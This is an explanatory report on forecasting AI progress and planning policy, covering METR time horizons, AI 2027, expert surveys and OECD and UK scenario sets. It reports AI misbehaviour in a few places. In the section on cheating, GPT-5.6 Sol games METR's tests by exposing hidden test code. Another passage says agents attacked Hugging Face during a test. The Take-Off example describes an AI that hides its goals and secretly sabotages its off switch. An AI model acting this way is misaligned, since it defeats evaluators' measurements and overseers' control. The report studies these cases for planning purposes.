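The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch index:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted success rate, $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a 4-hour horizon at 80%.

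A 16-hour horizon describes how long tasks take people, not how long a model works without help. Agents usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon may also be much more likely to succeed at some 16-hour tasks than at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its horizon on the original set. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

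| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

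The values from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) re-estimated its series with more tasks. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the 2025 values in the table are probably slightly too high.

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts and which tasks are used. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. With the larger set of tasks, METR got 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The old set gave 165 days from 2023. The larger set gave a shorter time mainly because its new tasks lowered GPT-4's scores and raised GPT-5's.

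Later estimates fall between these extremes. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gave roughly four months.

#### From two working days to a working month

Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will be able to do software tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from tasks of $h$ hours, this requires $\log_2(167/h)$ doublings. From Mythos Preview's 16 hours, that is 3.4 doublings, which would take about 10 months if doublings take 89 days each, 14 months if they take four months each, or 23 months if they take 207 days each.

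METR's 95% interval for the 16-hour estimate runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the planner should repeat the calculation for both ends. The dates below count from mid-March 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 13 months (April 2027) | 17 months (August 2027) | 29 months (August 2028) |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months (January 2027) | 14 months (May 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
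| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5 months (August 2026) | 6 months (September 2026) | 11 months (February 2027) |

The dates span two years, and two of them have already passed. METR could not have confirmed either, because its task set contains nothing longer than 30 hours.

According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR warns that its measurements at 16 hours and above are not robust enough for this kind of extrapolation, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long. An outside estimate in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put the same model's horizon at 87 hours. If that is right, the horizon in March was less than one doubling short of a working month.

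METR also had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more in January, and relied on estimates for the rest. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR suggests a correction of around 30% but cannot rule out anything from zero to 60%.

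The fitted curve can also give a shorter horizon when a model does better. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The perfect scores on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published, which a model might have seen in training, cut the horizon to about seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the difference mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

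Errors of this size move the date relatively little because the horizon grows exponentially. Cutting the starting value by 40% adds about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months if the horizon doubles every four months. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any particular model.

#### When the model cheats

The largest uncertainty so far came from a model cheating on its tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

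| How METR counts the cheating | 50% time horizon | Date of a 167-hour horizon, at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | October 2027 |
| Not at all (METR discards the attempts) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | November 2026 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Already passed |

METR does not regard any of these horizons as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a flaw in the test. Discarding such attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

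OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

#### From a horizon to a stage

Even a precise horizon would not determine when a stage begins, because the date also depends on the success rate required. Bloomberg described OpenAI's level 3 as a system that can spend several days acting for a user. If "several days" means 24 hours of human work at a 50% success rate, the threshold lies inside Mythos Preview's interval, so the model may or may not have reached it. Customers would probably want a higher success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. Requiring 80% would therefore delay the stage by a little over two doublings, or around nine months at the four-month rate.

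The kind of work matters even more. According to a January 2026 post on the limits of time horizons by one of the original paper's main authors (METR, 2026), horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both horizons grew at the same rate, the one for visual tasks would lag by five to seven doublings. A model from late 2025 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

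The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. When METR compared groups on its own software problems, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons are closer to the contractors' times because its tasks need no background knowledge. A 167-hour horizon might therefore correspond to only a few days' work for an experienced employee. Most month-long jobs also involve colleagues, whereas METR's tasks are done alone. According to the same post, this means there is no right answer about what a horizon of years would mean for a real job.

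#### How the extrapolations have fared

Kwa and colleagues calculated that a simple extrapolation would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress since then has been faster than their trend. With a 207-day doubling time, o3's two-hour horizon in April 2025 would have grown to about six hours by March 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 8.5 hours. The gap may be partly because they fitted their trend to six years of data, while growth had already sped up by 2024. They noticed that o3 was above the trend and said that growth might have accelerated.

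A forecast on a narrower measure became outdated even sooner. *Think Fast* estimated how long a task models can do without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it projected that this horizon would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up on OpenAI's model from September, found that the horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is eight minutes to an hour because few of the tests were still hard for Astra, but the forecast of 30 minutes by 2030 looks several years too late.

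Both of these misses were in the same direction, but extrapolating a trend can also produce the opposite error, because it doesn't account for what might end the trend, such as a shortage of data, money or electricity.

### Modelling AI's effect on AI research

A simple extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. This assumption may fail once AI does much of the research that improves AI, so some forecasters model this feedback. They estimate when AI will be able to do a certain part of AI research, how much that will speed up the rest, and how soon the next ability will arrive at the new speed. Then they repeat the calculation from there.

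The time between milestones depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. Suppose the work between two milestones would take human researchers 24 months. If AI triples their overall pace, the work takes eight months. But if AI only speeds up coding, and coding is half the work, the experiments and meetings still take 12 months, even if coding takes no time at all.

People also misjudge how much AI tools speed them up. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 took 19% longer on tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but a modeller who relied on interviews at an AI company could still assume a speed-up that did not exist.

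Earlier models started from computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford that much. Her median date was around 2050. Later analyses using similar models with newer trends arrived at about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity vary by several orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the biological assumptions can shift the result by decades. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Under many assumptions, the step from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace the researchers takes only a few years.

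#### AI 2027

The best-known pathway of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company through four milestones:

1. A *superhuman coder* does any programming job at an AI company as well as its best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. It arrives in March 2027.
2. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all the cognitive work of AI research. It arrives by September.
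3. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is far better at that work than any person.
4. *Artificial superintelligence* is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. If the company does not slow down, it arrives by the end of the year.

Coding comes first because a computer can check much of it. Each milestone is then expected to speed up work on the next, so the gaps between them shrink. A reader who doubts that faster coding speeds up research very much can accept the first milestone and its date but reject the other three.

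The authors said that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later, but many readers took the title as a prediction. The most likely year and the median can differ by years when a forecast has a long tail. A forecaster might give 2027 a probability of 15%, more than any other year, and still think the milestone will more likely than not come after 2030.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario AI 2027. Measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If the whole timeline ran at that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029. This adjustment is generous to the scenario because the grades cover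 only the months before AI was supposed to speed up AI research much, so they give little evidence about whether the later milestones would follow in such quick succession.

By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate from around 2027 to around 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months and moved their dates earlier. Because new data can shift these dates by years within months, they are a weak basis for a law that takes three years to draft.

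The group's newer model shows why the dates are so unstable. One input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR's January post, changing this input alone can move the forecast date of the first "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the effect. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings, which would take it from 16 hours to about eight working years, and the next one takes four months. If every doubling takes the same time, all ten take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64. In the shrinking case, the total can never exceed

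$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40 \text{ months},$$

so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. That sounds absurd, but there is a serious argument for it. A system that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition, so a path that leads to AGI has to reach one eventually. The argument does not reveal when the doublings start to shrink, or by how much, and there is little data on either.

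#### OpenAI's research targets

In October 2025, OpenAI announced target dates for two stages of its own: an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it reported in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first target by its own measurements.

The company describes the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, in Help Net Security (2026), reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. METR's tests involve no human intervention, so OpenAI's results are not comparable with METR's horizons. A system that needs this much help can still be useful, but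 the announcement is not evidence that it can work independently for several days.

The target also sets different conditions from OpenAI's own safety threshold for the same ability. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement. METR agreed that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the July finding does not contradict the September one.

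METR's trend can be used as a rough check on the next target, an "automated researcher" by March 2028, 18 months after the intern. If the intern handles tasks of 24 working hours, a four-month doubling time would raise task length to about 540 hours by then, or a little over three working months. A 207-day doubling time would raise it to only about 150 hours. The ability to carry out a three-month project alone is a plausible minimum for an "automated researcher", so meeting the target seems to require the recent, faster trend to continue.

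A company's target, such as OpenAI's, differs somewhat from a forecast because the company can spend more to reach it and decides what counts as success. Anthropic's dates are closer to forecasts. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that models would match Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. Neither period has ended, and neither statement includes a test for whether the systems have arrived.

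### Asking experts and forecasters

A survey needs no model, because respondents can weigh any evidence they like. The organisers describe a milestone and ask each respondent either for the probability that it will happen by a given year or for the year by which it has a given probability. They usually report the median. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who publish at AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast and update it at any time.

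| Source | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | High-level machine intelligence: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
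| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes four tests, including a conversation test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": one system passes a harder conversation test, exams and programming tasks, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

The 69-year gap between the two milestones in the 2023 AI Impacts survey is hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. Some respondents may have understood it that way, but the survey told them to consider feasibility and disregard adoption. More likely, people give different answers when they picture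 a list of tasks than when they picture a surgeon or a judge.

Sarma and colleagues also describe high-level machine intelligence in two ways, as outperforming people at every task and as doing most professions as well as a typical person. The second description, from an older survey, is much easier to satisfy. A reader who applied it to the 2047 date would think AI researchers expect much slower progress than they do.

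The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median chance of that is 80%. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the year by which AGI is more likely than not would be later. The question also depends on whether most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so the panel both makes the forecast and decides whether it came true.

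Metaculus has the most concrete milestones, since a tester can check each part. Sarma and colleagues think such questions produce earlier dates, because a checkable target is narrower than AGI as most people understand it. That clearly applies to the "weakly general AI" question, but less clearly to the other one. The other question requires a robot, so a system that could replace every lawyer and programmer but couldn't assemble a model car would not count.

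#### How the surveys have fared

Nobody can grade these forecasts yet, because none of the milestones has definitely arrived. Older forecasts give little reason to trust them. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked.

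Recent forecasts have moved earlier by many more years than passed between them. The AI Impacts median moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. On Metaculus, the median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from 50 years to seven. A revision that large should have been rare if the 2020 forecasters had judged their own uncertainty correctly.

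Forecasts of smaller events are easier to check, and they suggest that experts have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In 2025 the institute asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower. OpenAI's disputed proof concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If that proof settles the prize question, AI will have solved one of the problems about 14 years before the deadline.

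An expert can be too cautious about benchmarks without being too cautious about AGI. They could expect AI to take longer to pass every exam than it does, and still be right that exams leave out most of what a job requires.

### Disagreement about definitions and disagreement about speed

The median dates from the surveys and Metaculus run from 2028 to 2116, but much of that range comes from people answering different questions. For example, the Metaculus date of 2032 is for a milestone defined by four tests, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is for one that covers every non-physical occupation, so the same person could consistently give both dates.

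Forecasts have to concern the same milestone to show disagreement about speed. The institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their median answers differed by only three years. The experts were deeply divided on the Millennium Prize question, which doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. The AI Futures model uses one definition of an automated coder, but its date for that milestone ranges from 2028 to 2050 depending on a single assumption about the pace of progress.

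Sarma and colleagues conclude, in a review that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still predict very different dates. The review attributes the remaining disagreement to three questions.

Those who think current methods can reach AGI with more computing power and modest improvements expect it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it needs new architectures tend to say the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and the more sceptical among them say the 2050s or later. The review suggests watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The first group's case gets stronger if the resulting models improve on unfamiliar problems as well as the usual tests, and the second group's does if they improve only on the usual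 tests.

*How fast will AI spread?* Factories took two to four decades to become measurably more productive after they began adopting electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up is much easier than reorganising a company. A study of Danish workers found that AI had very little effect on the labour market through early 2024.

People disagree about how quickly AI will progress after it reaches human level. Some expect progress to speed up gradually and in public view, while others expect several years of progress within months, inside a laboratory. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress even after AI has automated the research. People also define "fast" and "slow" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the transition to superintelligence fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a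 transition slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, which would still be faster than any growth in history. A transition that is slow by Christiano's definition could therefore still be too fast for most legislatures to keep up with.

The review rates specific dates as the least reliable kind of evidence, but it rates the general shift towards earlier dates as among the most reliable because surveys, forecasting platforms and models all moved that way. These methods are not fully independent, however, because Kokotajlo's group builds METR's time horizons into its model, and Metaculus forecasters can read both before they enter a date. A flaw in METR's longest tasks could therefore shift the dates from all three methods earlier together.

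Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip became a schedule that the semiconductor industry worked to meet, because companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind. OpenAI's March 2028 date could work the same way. If competitors believe it, they may spend more to get there first, which would help make the forecast come true.

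## How do governments plan when the path may branch?

Planners who cannot trust any date for a stage can use scenario planning. They pick a year, describe several worlds that could exist by then, with AI at different stages, and assess how a proposed policy would work in each. *AI 2027* tells one story with a date for every milestone, whereas a set of scenarios for 2030 describes several levels of capability that AI could have in that year.

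### The OECD's four scenarios

In a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues set out four broad ways AI could develop by 2030. They reviewed research, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and used foresight methods such as mapping the main drivers of change. They extended past trends in the length of tasks AI can complete only to supplement this work. Their evidence stops in October 2025, and the paper does not represent the OECD's official views.

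- *Progress Stalls.* AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025, although the products built on it are better. The speed of passenger aircraft followed this pattern, rising quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at about 500 knots.
- *Progress Slows.* AI is a useful assistant for well-defined computer tasks that take people hours or days, but people still review important decisions. Antibiotic discovery slowed like this after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones.
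- *Progress Continues.* AI can do many professional tasks that take people about a month, provided they are entirely digital. People set the goals and limits. The model here is Moore's law, with its five decades of steady doubling.
- *Progress Accelerates.* AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, and can revise its own plans as circumstances change. The cost of DNA sequencing improved at this kind of increasing rate between 2000 and 2020.

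The historical comparisons show that technologies have followed all four patterns, but they are not evidence of which one AI will follow.

Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario hypothetical ratings on the OECD's nine scales, where 5 is roughly human level. The ratings for Stalls match the actual ratings for late 2024.

| Ability | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
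| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The Slows and Continues scenarios have the same ratings for language and social interaction, so a minister might not be able to tell them apart by chatting with an AI system. The other seven abilities are all one level higher in Continues. Better problem solving and metacognition let AI in Continues keep a month-long project on course with only broad instructions, while in Slows it needs a clearly defined task and more guidance. Regular automated retraining also lets AI in Continues learn on the job to some extent, while in Slows it struggles to learn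 new skills after release unless someone fine-tunes it for the work. Robots in Continues can do some jobs among people and in changing conditions, but in Slows they mostly stay in settings such as laboratories and warehouses. A labour ministry would therefore learn more from how long AI can work without correction than from how well it talks.

These four scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Since that may not happen, each scenario also has two variants. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of Continues, developers fail to solve the problem of memory. The rating for knowledge, learning and memory falls to 3. Problem solving also falls to 3 and social interaction to 2, because both depend on memory. Such a system could finish a complicated project, but would probably fail if it had to learn a client's business along the way. It is better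 than AI in Slows at five abilities, equal at three and worse at one, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale.

The "AGI" variant of Accelerates raises the two physical abilities from 4 to 5, which makes AI human-level on every scale. The main Accelerates scenario falls short of this version of AGI only because of its robots, so it would already be AGI under a definition limited to cognitive tasks. A "Superintelligence" variant goes above 5 on the other seven scales.

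#### Task lengths that are already out of date

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scenarios with the length of software task that AI could complete half the time in mid-2030:

| Scenario | Assumption | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The time horizon doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | The horizon keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days |
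| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over 1 month |

The paper's month has 43,830 minutes, so its days seem to be 24 hours long. If so, 24 days is 576 hours of work, or about three and a half working months.

METR's estimate of the best model's time horizon had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper came out, which was already three times the length given for Stalls in 2030. The faster scenarios were also too slow. The paper starts from 137 minutes, METR's original estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025. Both Continues and Accelerates then imply a horizon of four and a half to five hours by March 2026, when METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had changed its task set in between, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes, but one doubling from that value still gives only about seven hours. AI progress could still stall at a higher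 level than the paper expected, but planners who want to use these task lengths as warning signs should update them first.

#### No probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios because they think the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even over several decades. When asked what they expected, the experts described something like the Slows or Continues scenarios. The paper therefore gives some indication of which scenarios are more likely, but not of how much more likely.

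### The UK's five scenarios

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, covers much more than what AI can do. Its scenarios combine six "critical uncertainties", which are factors that will strongly influence the future of AI and are hard to predict:

- *Capability*: how fast AI improves, and in which fields.
- *Distribution and model access*: who develops the best systems, and who can use them.
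- *Security*: whether AI stays under control, and how well criminals and hostile states can exploit it.
- *Adoption*: how widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they give it.
- *Labour displacement*: whether AI mainly replaces workers or helps them.
- *Global cooperation*: whether countries agree on rules or compete without them.

Capability follows one of three trajectories. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The other uncertainties divide the first two trajectories into two scenarios each. Every uncertainty gets a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

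| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A staged pathway based on capability would put Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy at the same stage, because in both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the jobs that can be done remotely, unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad. An employment ministry would need very different policies for the two scenarios, but it could not use a capability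 test to predict which one was coming.

The scores are relative to the present, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The UK set therefore has no equivalent of the OECD's Stalls scenario. GO-Science lists continued improvement among its main findings, but it could hardly have found anything else, since AI improves in all of its scenarios. A hospital that plans to buy AI now because it expects much better versions later should also test that plan against Stalls.

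### How 32 combinations became five

The method dates from 2023, when GO-Science prepared its first set of scenarios with the help of more than 70 experts. That set had five uncertainties, because labour displacement was not yet separate from adoption. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 (2⁵) possible combinations.

The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or self-contradictory. If the experts had decided, for example, that very weak AI could not also be in very heavy use, that one judgement would have removed eight of the 32 combinations, since the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. In the actual exercise, thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they considered the most diverse and informative.

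The experts were not voting on likelihood, so the number of scenarios of a given kind does not indicate probability. Two of the current five describe slow progress, but that does not imply a 40% chance of it. Adding a sixth uncertainty would double the number of combinations to 64. For the 2026 set, GO-Science describes rewriting and replacing the earlier scenarios but does not mention a new shortlist or vote.

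### Did the first set cover what happened?

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) was a quick piece of work for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The government did not publish it until April 2025, and replaced it 14 months later. An annex to the new report compares the two sets:

| First set | 2026 set | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1, but AI no longer conclusively disappoints |
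| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | A new scenario, partly to balance risks with opportunities |

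(The annex also says that Slow Burn's score for access rose from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself gives it a 3.)

At least one of these changes corrected an inconsistency rather than responding to events. The AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario originally combined mass automation with only moderate use of AI, but GO-Science now points out that AI cannot displace workers on that scale unless a great many firms adopt it.

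Nobody can say until 2030 which scenario was closest, but several developments have matched the first set. It included scenarios with rapid progress and with powerful open models, some of them run by authoritarian states. By 2026, Chinese companies led the world in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

The first set missed one important combination: highly capable AI in heavy use with poor safety. Its scenario with the lowest safety score (1) scored only 2 for use, and the scenario with the highest use score (5) scored 4 for safety. In reality, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Take-Off now covers this combination, with scores of 4 for adoption and 1 for security.

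The first set also had no scenario with a cooperation score above 3. GO-Science left out largely favourable futures because most of its experts thought governments would have to act to bring one about. A department could use the set to look for dangers, but it would have had trouble checking whether a rule would be too strict if things went well.

### One rule in three scenarios

GO-Science recommends "stress-testing" a policy by asking in each scenario what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what officials would have to change. The result depends on which scenarios officials choose. The UK's health department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it assumed advanced AI would exist and wanted to know how the health service would deploy and govern it. That question is reasonable, but the department could not use those three scenarios to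 tell whether its plans would waste money if progress slowed.

The following example uses one scenario from each capability trajectory. Suppose a government wants to let an AI system decide claims for disability benefit, and drafts a law with four safeguards:

1. An official reviews every refusal before it takes effect.
2. The agency keeps a record of the evidence and the decision.
3. A claimant can appeal to a person who decides the claim afresh.
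4. The agency can switch the system off and handle claims without it.

In the **Slow Burn** scenario, AI still needs occasional human help, and the public is wary of it. If 5% of refusals are wrong and an official reviews 24 a day, they will find about one mistake every day. Review is then clearly useful, and officials are likely to stay alert. The other safeguards work too, and the agency still has staff who know how to decide a claim.

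In the **Transformation Economy**, errors are now rare. If one refusal in a thousand is wrong, the same official will see a mistake about once every two months, and may well stop looking carefully. In this scenario, people overrule AI less and less. Claims may also multiply because everyone can get expert help drafting them. Reviewing 100,000 refusals a year at 20 minutes each would take about 20 full-time officials, and 400,000 would take about 80. Experienced staff are hard to find by then because firms have almost stopped hiring beginners.

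The government could have officials review a random sample instead of everything, and plant some mistakes in the sample to check that they are paying attention. Records and appeals would still work, but the agency would gradually lose its ability to operate without AI unless it kept some people in practice.

In the Take-Off scenario, the leading AI system hides its goals, and nobody can verify its reasoning. Officials approve recommendations they barely understand, so reviewing every one gives false reassurance. Records are useful only if the AI system cannot alter them, so separate, simple software has to keep them. For an appeal to be useful, the person deciding it has to read the original medical letters, not the AI system's summary. The off switch matters most in this scenario but is also hardest to rely on, because the system secretly sabotages attempts to limit its autonomy.

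Universal review works well only in Slow Burn. The other three safeguards are worth having in all three scenarios, as long as the law includes the stricter conditions that Take-Off requires. Separate records and appeals based on original documents would cost relatively little even in Slow Burn, so the government could require them from the start. It could set the amount of routine review according to the error rate that independent checks find. Because experienced staff take years to train, the agency would have to start preparing for the off switch long before it knew which scenario it was in.

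### What scenarios leave out

A finance ministry cannot use scenarios without probabilities to decide where to spend first. For example, it cannot use them to choose between a measure that helps only in Slow Burn and one that helps only in Take-Off when it has money for just one. The usual response is to start with measures that help in every scenario. GO-Science lists reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely and strengthening international collaboration. These are sensible aims, but so broad that a ministry would still have to decide which programmes to fund.

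GO-Science also argues that calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but the ministry still has to divide its budget, and any division gives some futures more weight than others. It can make that judgement explicit by working out a break-even probability. Suppose training reserve staff costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of losses in Take-Off but none in any other scenario. The training is then worth paying for if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%, so officials only have to agree on whether it is.

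Both UK scenario sets also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test a policy against a world without that policy. This makes the futures look more fixed than they are. It is also a little inconsistent, because the scenarios include actions by other governments, such as allies agreeing on safety standards in Augmented Growth and the US government controlling access to the best systems in Take-Off. As a partial remedy, GO-Science recommends "backcasting", in which officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. It also tells them to ask whether their own proposal makes some scenarios more likely.

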